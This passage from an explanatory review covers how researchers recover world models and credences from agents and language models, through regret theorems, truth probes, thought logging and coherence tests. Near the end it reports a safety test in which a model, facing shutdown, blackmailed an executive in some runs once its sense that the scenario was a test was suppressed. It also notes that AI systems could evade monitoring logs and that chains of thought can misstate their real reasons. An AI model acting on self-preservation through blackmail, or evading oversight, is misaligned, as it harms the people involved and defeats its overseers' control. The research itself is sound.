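The explanation is that the proof defines goals in terms of the real states, whether or not the agent can observe them. For example, a blindfolded robot might have to turn left if the lift will arrive at most 25 times in 50 presses, and right if it will arrive more often. After turning, it can wander at random, pressing everything it bumps into. There is no time limit, so it will eventually press the lift button 50 times, without knowing when it did so or whether the lift came. Random wandering is optimal here, and the robot needs its knowledge of the lift only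 to choose the first turn.

The robot can make that turn correctly for every k only if its policy reflects the real value of P. But P describes how lifts behave in general, not whether this lift is running now. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. He leaves open which transition probabilities an optimal agent would reveal in that case, and adds that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less than quick success.

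### Betting on what comes next

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about observations. Their basic unit is a test: a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. For example, the actions might be "press the button and wait", and the result "the door opens". After a history h of observations and actions, test T succeeds with some probability p_T(h). In the robot's building, this probability is 0.20 if the hall was dark and 0.90 if it was lit, assuming that the door opens exactly when the lift is running. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for all tests. Unlike the P of the earlier theorems, it changes with what the agent has observed, so it contains information about the present situation.

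Each test also defines a bet. The agent announces "yes" or "no", carries out the actions, and succeeds if its announcement was correct. Let m be the margin, the distance between p_T(h) and 1/2. The better bet succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with 1/2 − m. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, it loses 2mw compared with always choosing the better one. Dividing by the best success rate gives its regret:

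$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

At a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.02 chooses the wrong bet with probability 0.03. At a margin of 0.01, the same regret allows it to choose wrongly about half the time, because the two bets are nearly equal and a mistake adds little regret. Low regret is therefore evidence only about predictions that are clearly better than a coin toss.

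This argument works for random policies and needs only a bound on average regret. Suppose an agent's average regret over many histories and tests is 0.02, and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.25. On those tests, it chooses the wrong bet at most 6% of the time on average. Nayebi also applies the argument to fully observed environments, where low average regret on the "at most k" goals limits the average error of the recovered transition probabilities. A few probabilities could still be badly wrong.

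These bets show which result the agent should expect, but not how strongly. An optimal agent bets "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments that have the same best bet on every test after a certain history, although some of the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, he adds a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of success. If there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, the robot in the dark hall should prefer the lift test to only the first two. Two choices out of ten give an estimate of 0.20.

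This is close to Ramsey's method, with known lotteries in place of known utilities, but it makes a different assumption. Ramsey measures what the agent believes, on the assumption that its preferences are rational. Nayebi's theorem recovers the correct probability given the history, on the assumption that the agent chooses well. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

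$$2\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

For an agent with no regret and ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. With a regret of 0.02, the limit rises to 0.21. An agent that treats a probability of 0.6 as 0.8 makes the wrong choice only when the lottery's chance lies between those two values. Averaged over all lotteries from 0 to 1, this lowers its success rate by 0.02. Good performance therefore puts only a loose limit on how inaccurate an agent's credences can be.

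### Histories that memory must keep apart

Two robots stand at identical lift doors with identical camera images. One walked through a dark hall and the other through a lit one. If a robot's memory were in the same state in both cases, it would announce "the door will open" with the same probability q. After the dark hall, the correct bet is "no", with a margin of 0.30, and after the lit hall it is "yes", with a margin of 0.40. The average regret over the two cases is

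$$\tfrac12\left(0.75\,q + 0.89\,(1-q)\right)$$

This is smallest at q = 1, where it equals 0.375. A robot whose average regret is below 0.375 must therefore keep some record that distinguishes the dark hall from the lit one.

Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem generalises this example. ("Aliasing" means that two different histories leave the memory in the same state.) Take pairs of histories that end with the same observation, and a margin γ. Let A be how often a randomly chosen pair and test meet two conditions: the memory is the same after both histories, and the test's success probability is at least 1/2 + γ after one of them and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. The average regret is then at least

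$$A\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.30 and A = 1, the minimum regret is 0.375, as in the example. If A is only 0.1, the minimum regret is 0.0375, so an agent can perform well overall even if its memory confuses a few important situations.

The theorem also applies only when the best bets after the two histories are opposite. If the lift will come with probability 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after the other, "yes" is the better bet in both cases and the memory doesn't have to distinguish them. It would have to if the agent were choosing between a bet on the lift and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of success.

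Nayebi calls the memory the theorem requires belief-like, but an agent can meet the requirement without storing any probabilities. A complete recording of everything the robot has seen is enough, because it differs between the dark hall and the lit one. A transformer with both halls in its context therefore satisfies the condition before it has computed anything. It would still have to turn the recording into a good bet, but the theorem doesn't determine at what stage it does so, or whether any readout of its activations would find the 0.20.

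Nayebi also shows that agents facing several separate groups of tests must preserve the important distinctions within each group in memory, a property he calls informational modularity. This is weaker than the factored representations found in trained transformers, because it doesn't require the agent to store each group's distinctions in a separate part of its memory.

Some facts about an environment can't be recovered from an agent's behaviour, even if the agent performs perfectly on these goals. Suppose that each of two buttons calls the lift with probability 0.5. In one building, a hidden random event decides at each attempt whether both buttons work or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them works. If the robot presses the left button and nothing happens, the right one would also have failed in the first building but would have worked in the second. But the robot can only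 press one button at a time, and each has a success rate of 0.5 in both buildings, so the best policy is the same in both.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Nayebi proves that even exactly recovered transition probabilities don't, in general, determine the answers. They do determine how likely each outcome is if the agent takes a given action now, which is all it needs for planning. *General agents contain world models* makes the related point that when two variables in the state change together, such as power and lift, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one causes the other.

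### What it means to contain a model

The theorems show that the agent's policy contains enough information to work out a model of the environment, but agents could hold that information in very different forms. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 tries for each, there are 100,000 either-or goals. A programmer could store the right first move for each goal in a table and add a routine for walking from one state to another. The program would contain no probabilities, but the points in the table where the right move switches would determine every transition probability to within about 0.02.

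The recovered information comes from the agent. The readout only looks for the point where the agent's answers change, so it is too simple to do the inference itself. Someone who had never visited the building could use this information to predict how the lifts behave. The theorems don't show whether the agent can use the same information for new kinds of goals, as an agent that planned with an explicit model could. *General agents contain world models* states that it does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

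The paper concludes that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. Model-free training adjusts a policy directly, without building an explicit model to plan with, and part of its appeal is that it seems to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent trained this way must still learn how the world works, even if it stores that information in an unrecognisable form.

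The theorems also don't predict the tidy geometry researchers have found in the activations of small transformers. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests have equivalent memories if neither keeps distinctions that the tests don't require. But "equivalent" only means that the two agents' memory states correspond one to one. One agent could arrange its states in a triangle by probability, and the other could number them in random order.

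Applying the theorems to a real agent requires knowing its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. Calculating what that policy would achieve generally requires already knowing the environment's transition probabilities. *General agents contain world models* suggests extracting models from agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do, which could help the supervisors check the agents' plans. In that case, nobody could measure the regret directly, so the supervisors would have to trust that the agent was competent before they could trust the model. Also, if an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, the model recovered from its behaviour will be less accurate than the one it has. Examining its activations might recover the missing information.

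The tasks also limit which facts an agent has to learn. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals". Suppose the robot's deliveries always go to a porter on the sixth floor, so success depends only on the lift. The robot could have zero regret without recording any evidence about whether the customer is at home. Its choices would then be consistent with a credence of 0.75 that the customer is in, a credence of 0.10, or no credence about the customer.

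## Looking for credences in propositions inside language models

It is hard to measure a language model's credences by offering it bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't collect its winnings and might not care about money if it could. But researchers can read every activation while the model processes a sentence, and change any of them to see the effect.

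In the experiments on Mess3 and similar processes, researchers could calculate the correct belief after every token. Nobody can calculate how confident an ideal reader of a language model's training text should be that comets orbit the sun. Researchers instead give the model a sentence and look in its activations for signs of whether it treats the sentence as true. They know only whether the sentence is true, so they can compare the result with 1 or 0, but not with a correct credence in between. They also choose the proposition, which the model might never have evaluated otherwise. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's active judgements are in its activations and its standing beliefs are in its weights. If so, a probe of the activations detects a judgement that the sentence itself prompted.

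### Training a probe on true and false sentences

A truth probe is a readout that researchers fit to separate true sentences from false ones. For each labelled sentence, they record the model's activations a, usually in a late layer and near the end of the sentence. Information flows only forwards in these models, so earlier positions haven't received all of it. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

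$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + c)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant c to minimise the negative log probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The trained probe then receives only the activations for new sentences, not the words.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained similar probes on OPT, a language model from Meta, using three hidden layers instead of the single weighted sum. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning about animals alone. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30b, with 10,000 further statements about capital cities. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the held-out statements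 correctly, depending on the subject and the layer probed.

They then added the word "not". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover the three layers they tested:

| Test | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, probe trained on other subjects without negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, probe trained on all original sentences and the other subject's negations | 53–60% | 57–63% |

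A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated science facts, because it would have misclassified every statement it got right without the "not". The actual scores fall between that and chance. In the last row, the training data included every test sentence without its "not", and the probes still did little better than chance.

A probe learns whatever separates the sentences labelled 1 from those labelled 0. The labels have to be beyond dispute, which excludes sentences like "France is hexagonal". Among sentences with undisputed labels, the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists. A probe that tracked any of these properties would score about as well as one that tracked truth. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better datasets can exclude all the alternatives. They may be too pessimistic about common belief, since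 a dataset can include well-documented misconceptions, which are widely believed but false. But we have no reliable list of sentences that experts are wrong about, because experts supply the labels.

Even an accurate probe might not report the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions but contradict all of them. Likewise, a probe that outputs 0.80 for a stopped lift in the dark hall may have learned only how often the lift is stopped there, even if the model represents no uncertainty about it.

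### Searching for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in 2022 as a way to do without labels. It uses pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so a representation of truth should give them opposite values. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the sentence and p⁻ its output for the negation, the probe minimises the average over all pairs of

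$$L = (1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term penalises outputs that don't sum to 1. A probe could reduce it to zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0. Before training, the researchers normalise the activations for each kind of sentence separately, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This is supposed to keep the probe from detecting which sentence contains the "not".

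The loss is defined without reference to truth and stays the same if the two outputs swap places, so minimising it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". It also penalises moderate credences, so at best such a probe can find what a model believes outright. In the dark hall, the robot's credences of 0.80 that the lift is stopped and 0.20 that it isn't would give a loss of 0.04, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would give a loss of only 0.0001.

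Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, slightly better than the models' own answers. The weakest result, 62%, was for GPT-J, the only model in the study with the decoder-only design of the GPT and LLaMA models. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, the loss fell almost to zero but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes' outputs averaged 0.97 or more for the original sentences and 0.04 or less for the negated ones, so the probes had learned to detect negation despite the normalisation. In the remaining layer, they had learned some other feature that also failed to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

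A better normalisation might hide the negation, but many other features would still satisfy the loss. For any sentence x and any property F that it may have,

$$P(x \text{ and } F) + P(\text{not } x \text{, or not } F) = 1$$

"True and commonly believed" therefore passes the test as well as "true" does. Herrmann and Levinstein add that truth in any single possible world also passes. In world 8 of the robot's table, the power is on, the lift is running and the customer is out. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence true in world 8 and 0 for every other sentence has zero loss and satisfies the probability axioms. But the robot in the dark hall has ruled out world 8, and its actual credences would have a higher loss because it is uncertain about both the lift and the customer.

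### Negation, new subjects and "neither"

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation for the failures on negated sentences in "Truth is Universal" (2024). They found that truth affects activations along two directions, one of which reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Let t be 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let s be 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. Then the activations are roughly

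$$a \approx a_0 + t\,g + t\,s\,k$$

where g and k are fixed vectors. Among affirmative sentences, true and false ones differ along g + k, and a probe trained only on these sentences may learn that direction. Among negated sentences, they differ along g − k. The probe's response to truth in negated sentences is then proportional to

$$(g + k)\cdot(g - k) = |g|^2 - |k|^2$$

If k is longer than g, this is negative, so the probe tends to rate negated falsehoods above negated truths and scores below chance. Training on a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements lets a probe find a direction that responds to g and ignores k. A classifier that used this structure reached 94% accuracy on factual statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training lacked this balance. In their test on science facts, negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data.

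Results conflict on whether truth probes transfer between tasks. In "Probing the Geometry of Truth" (2025), Yuntai Bao and colleagues found consistent truth directions in only some models, with clearer ones in more capable models. They also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on logical combinations and question answering. In "The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks" (2025), Waïss Azizian and colleagues found that classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and transferred poorly. But their classifiers predicted whether a model's own answer to a question was correct. A model may make arithmetic errors for different reasons than trivia errors, so this is weaker evidence about how it represents the truth of statements in its prompt.

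A probe with a single scale from false to true also can't distinguish balanced evidence from a subject the model has never encountered, because either could produce an output of 0.5. In "The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" (2025), Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad trained probes with a third answer, "neither", using statements about invented things. Across 16 open models, they found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from those for "true" and "false". The signals for "true" and "false" weren't always opposites, so subtracting a probe's output for "true" from 1 may not give the model's credence that the statement is false.

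How researchers label such statements can also change how the probe classifies other statements. Samantha Dies and colleagues varied the labels in "Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models" (2025). Relabelling statements about unfamiliar invented things flipped up to 40% of the probe's truth classifications, compared with at most 8.2% for statements from well-known fiction. The direction a probe finds therefore depends partly on what its designer counts as "not true", especially for subjects the model has never seen.

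### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers. For credences, it requires a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule, which an agent optimises on average only by stating its real credence. Squared error is strictly proper, but the loss in contrast-consistent search isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but found reasonableness too hard to test in a model trained on much of the internet. They also argue that true beliefs would explain a model's success. Requiring accuracy is sensible for finding beliefs, but accuracy can't be part of what beliefs are. The robot that blames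 a power cut for a blown fuse has a false belief that still explains why it uses the locker.

Coherence requires credences to obey the probability axioms and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same credence. Coherence also requires the method to work on combinations of sentences, such as two claims joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. World 8 shows why coherence alone isn't enough.

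Uniformity requires the same readout to work across subjects. If truth lies along one direction for statements about cities and the opposite direction for statements about numbers, a single probe can't work for both. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is pragmatic. A network that stored its credences differently for each subject would still have credences, but nobody could decode them for a new subject. Uniformity also isn't enough to identify beliefs, since a direction that detects the word "not" may work on every subject.

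Use requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on beliefs. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence of use. But the expected change generally depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things. An intervention may also change the answer directly instead of changing the belief. In the Mess3 network, for example, steering the decoded belief just before the output amounted to steering the prediction.

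Accuracy is the best established of the four standards, at least for short, uncontroversial statements. Coherence under negation has improved since 2023, but the probes described here mostly sort sentences into true and false, so they barely test whether a model's degrees of belief are coherent. Evidence on uniformity is mixed. There is some evidence for use, but it is narrow. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) asked models whether statements were true and changed their answers by altering activations along a candidate truth direction. This shows that the direction affects how a model judges statements, but it doesn't show that the direction also guides the model's advice or plans. None of these studies establishes that a single representation meets all four standards.

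Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time, which is a large omission for credences because belief-state experiments test updating at every token. A truth probe could be tested similarly if its outputs could credibly be read as probabilities. Suppose that, before the model reads about the hall, the probe gives 0.20 to "the power is out" and 0.16 to "the power is out and the lift is stopped". Under conditioning, the credence in "the lift is stopped" should be 0.16/0.20 = 0.80 once the model has read that the power is out. If the probe's outputs matched such predictions in many cases, that would be better evidence of credences than high accuracy on capital cities.

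### A running log of attitudes

A truth probe is used to answer one question about one sentence. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about a network and produce a running record of its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something, or having a credence of 0.25 that it will rain. In his example, the log of a chess-playing system lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. In the dark hall, the robot's log might contain the entry "judgement, credence 0.80: the lift is stopped".

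Thought logging belongs to what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which he contrasts with finding the concepts active in a network. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the network's attitude to the proposition, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from wanting one.

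In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis suggested a format for such entries. Each entry records how strongly a person believes or desires a proposition at a given time, and identifies the proposition by a sentence that expresses it in a given context. Chalmers would add other attitudes, such as intending and supposing, and ideally the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. A complete log could be infinite, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

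A log could still leave out part of an agent's beliefs. For the two lifts on one fuse, it would need an entry for "both lifts are running" as well as one for each lift, because the credence that both are running can't be worked out from the other two.

Chalmers judges existing methods by how close they come to such a log. Causal tracing finds the activations that a particular factual answer depends on. Researchers used it to find where a model stores the Eiffel Tower's location, then changed that location from Paris to Rome. The edited model produced advice to travel to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed a link between phrases more than a belief about where the tower is.

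Probes do better when researchers combine them with interventions. In a network trained on the board game Othello, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) decoded which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed a piece's colour in the network's internal representation, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. But standard probing needs labelled examples and a separate probe for each proposition, so it can't discover a belief that nobody anticipated. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) partly overcame this by decoding names and countries separately and finding which the model had bound together. Their method could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy from the parts "Greg" and "Italy". Chalmers considers this suggestive, though the method works only for sentences of a few fixed kinds.

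Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, about 100 of which are active at a time, and slightly under half seem to have an interpretable meaning. The features could provide a log of concepts, such as "Rwanda" or "sadness", but usually not of propositions. Some features may not represent concepts. For example, a "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter people without having a concept of sycophancy.

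Chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before answering, already consist of sentences and may include goals and probabilities. An accurate chain would be a thought log written by the model itself. But chains can misstate the real reasons for an answer, and they leave out much of the processing. If a model doesn't use a written chain to reach its answers, there is even less reason to trust one it writes on request.

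Chalmers concedes that no complete theory explains what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and he expects the programme to take decades. The concepts of belief and desire may also be too crude for AI systems, so he allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. By this definition, even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal. He suggests that a model whose answer changes with the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief to log. He accepts that a sophisticated system could evade a log meant to monitor it.

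### How much of the content resembles words

Logging attitudes in sentences would be easier if networks kept much of what they know in a form close to language. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of the activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has such a form. They looked for activity that disposes the model to say a particular word, either now or later. If h is the residual stream at position t in layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in h affects the final layer at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

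$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

If we multiply this matrix by the one that converts the final layer into token scores, we get one direction in layer ℓ for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many contexts separates the model's general disposition to say a token from the token's role in any one sentence. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the readout from successive layers showed "nine" and then "seven".

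At a typical position, about 25 of these directions were active above chance. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Even for a single concept, such as a sport or a country, only 6% to 7% of the variance in its representation lay along word-like directions. But this small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, then replaced the item's representation with another's before it answered. With both changes scaled to the same size, swapping only the word-like part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

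The 10% figure is a share of variance, which measures how strongly activity varies. It isn't the share of the model's knowledge that has a verbal form, because a direction with almost no variance can still carry information, as the Mess3 readout showed. The method also covers only words that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. In their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argue that 25 is probably too high as a count of ideas, because several words may describe one object or scene. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once.

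The words also don't form propositions. Gurnee and colleagues describe their readout as a "bag of concepts", which may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they fit together. For the robot's building, a list with "lift", "customer", "stopped" and "home" wouldn't show whether the lift or the customer had stopped, or which was at home. The model may represent these relations in a form the method can't detect.

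In one experiment that concerns uncertainty more directly, they replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. In the Mess3 network, an even belief lay between the corners of the triangle, but here the model seems to settle on one country. It may still have graded credences about facts, because a blend of two words is not evidence that each has a probability of 1/2, and such blends never occur in ordinary text.

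The researchers also tested whether word-like content affects the model's choices. In a safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The removed activity therefore does part of what a belief that the scenario is a test would do. But "fake" could apply to the emails, the company or the threat of shutdown. And because the researchers removed the directions entirely, the result doesn't show whether weaker activity along them would act as a lower credence.

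## Whether language models' probabilities are coherent

Several studies test coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief, more directly than truth probes do. If no single probability distribution over possible worlds would produce all of a model's probabilities, they can't all be credences over those worlds, even if each is useful on its own.

Researchers use the phrase "the model's probability" for three different things: the probability the network assigns to a token, such as "yes" after a question; the number the model writes when asked how likely a claim is; and a value that a probe reads from the activations. These can disagree about the same claim. A model that writes "0.70" may have given that string a token probability of 0.95, and a probe may return a third value.

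Token probabilities are always coherent as probabilities of texts. They sum to 1 at each position, and multiplying them along a sequence gives a proper distribution over sequences. But "Is the lift stopped?" and "Is the lift not stopped?" begin two different texts, and these rules don't guarantee that "yes" to one is as probable as "no" to the other. The probabilities can therefore be incoherent when researchers interpret them as probabilities of propositions.

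### Two tickets for 1.20

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p, and treats its credences as fair prices for bets. It pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if p is true and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if p is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 whether or not p is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 loses the same amount if it sells both tickets at 0.40 each, because it collects 0.80 and pays out 1.

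Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a finite set of credences exactly when they are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the size of the loss into a measure. Let c_i be the credence in event i, b_i the bookmaker's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and M_ij equal to 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

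$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - c_i) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ \left|\pi(i) - c_i\right|$$

The left side is the largest profit per unit staked that the bookmaker can guarantee. On the right, π ranges over all probability distributions over the worlds, so the right side is the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change to any one of them. For 0.6 and 0.6, the bookmaker stakes half a unit on each ticket and gains 0.10. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which changes each number by 0.10. (The pair 0.6 and 0.4 is also coherent but changes one number by 0.20.)

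Coherence doesn't require accuracy. An agent that is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

### Forecasts in separate conversations

Andrews and Sarkar tested the probabilities that 15 models stated. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range or combination of ranges. There were four ranges, which make 14 events if the combinations containing none and all of them are left out. They asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated the set for 100 pairs of share and date.

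In one bad case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the combined range. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a bookmaker who bets against the model at these probabilities, with a stake of a third of a unit on each of the three events, is certain to gain 0.011 units.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average loss of 0.002 per unit staked, compared with 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Accuracy varied much less, with the average squared error of the forecasts ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

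GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of repeated questions, so its incoherence isn't mainly random. It depends on what else is in the prompt. The remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the losses. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note of optimism about the share and from a self-described non-expert's gut feeling of 70%. Questions that linked two shares or two days also increased the losses, but asking about all 14 events in one query reduced them almost to zero.

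That result has two possible explanations. The model may have a single distribution over returns but report it inaccurately when queried about one event at a time. Or it may have no such distribution and compute numbers that add up when the query presents the events together, as a person with no opinion about the share could do with pencil and paper. Changing an irrelevant remark in the joint query would help distinguish these explanations, because numbers computed on the spot should shift more than those from a settled distribution.

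### One model, two readouts

A typed-decision model answers a declared question with a probability instead of text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared one such model, TypeSafe's Jev, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on 160 items with three possible labels each. In most items, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every label X, they asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. From Qwen3.8-27B they collected both the token probability of "yes" and a number the model wrote.

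| 480 pairs of questions | Jev's output | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sum of the two answers | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Both answers above 0.5 | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Both answers below 0.5 | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. The network was too reluctant to affirm statements by this measure, but slightly too willing by the other measure on the same questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how the probabilities are read out.

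Jev did better but isn't coherent either. When it is asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities sum to 1.14 on average. Its error on negated pairs is about five times what the small variations between repeated calls would produce. Asking Jev all the questions about an item in one request made no difference, whereas doing the same with GPT-OSS-120B nearly removed its incoherence. This may be because GPT-OSS-120B can reason in writing before it answers.

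*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) derives its tests from a single probability measure over worlds. In each world, exactly one answer to a question is correct, and the model's credence in an answer is the total probability of the worlds where that answer is correct. Credences in all the possible answers must therefore sum to 1. For a question that takes two steps, such as naming the birthplace of a film's director, the credence in the whole answer must equal the credence in the first step times the credence in the second given the first. A coherent model therefore can't be more confident about the whole question than about the second step once it has been told the first.

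They applied these tests to three measures of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking's confidence: the probability it stated, the token probability of "True" when it checked an answer, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. The share estimates the total token probability of all the ways of wording an answer. For rival answers to factual questions, the sum of the stated probabilities differed from 1 by 5.1 on average, because the model was almost certain of whichever answer it had just given. The shares sum to 1 automatically, but in 31% of the two-step questions, the share for the whole question was higher than the share for its second step. The stated probabilities missed the product rule by only 0.06, but this was because most of them were close to 1, and so were their products.

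Matta and colleagues attribute the 31% violation rate to the model itself, but their own framework doesn't support that conclusion. As they explain, a failed test shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the readout measures them inaccurately, or both. They would blame the beliefs only if the readout gave the same number for paraphrases of a question, but the shares differed between paraphrases by 0.16 on average. Chance must also account for some of the violations, because with 16 samples a share near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125.

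If the share of samples that give an answer is taken as the model's credence in it, that credence depends partly on the sampling temperature the researcher chooses. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. If a model gives two one-word answers token probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the first will appear in 94% of samples at this temperature.

### Small corrections to a probe's values

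*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses values read from a model's activations to measure how stable a belief is alongside the other things the model accepts. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the belief about Oslo less stable. The paper's measure, graded belief stability, takes the claims a model doesn't reject and gives the share under which support for the belief stays above a threshold.

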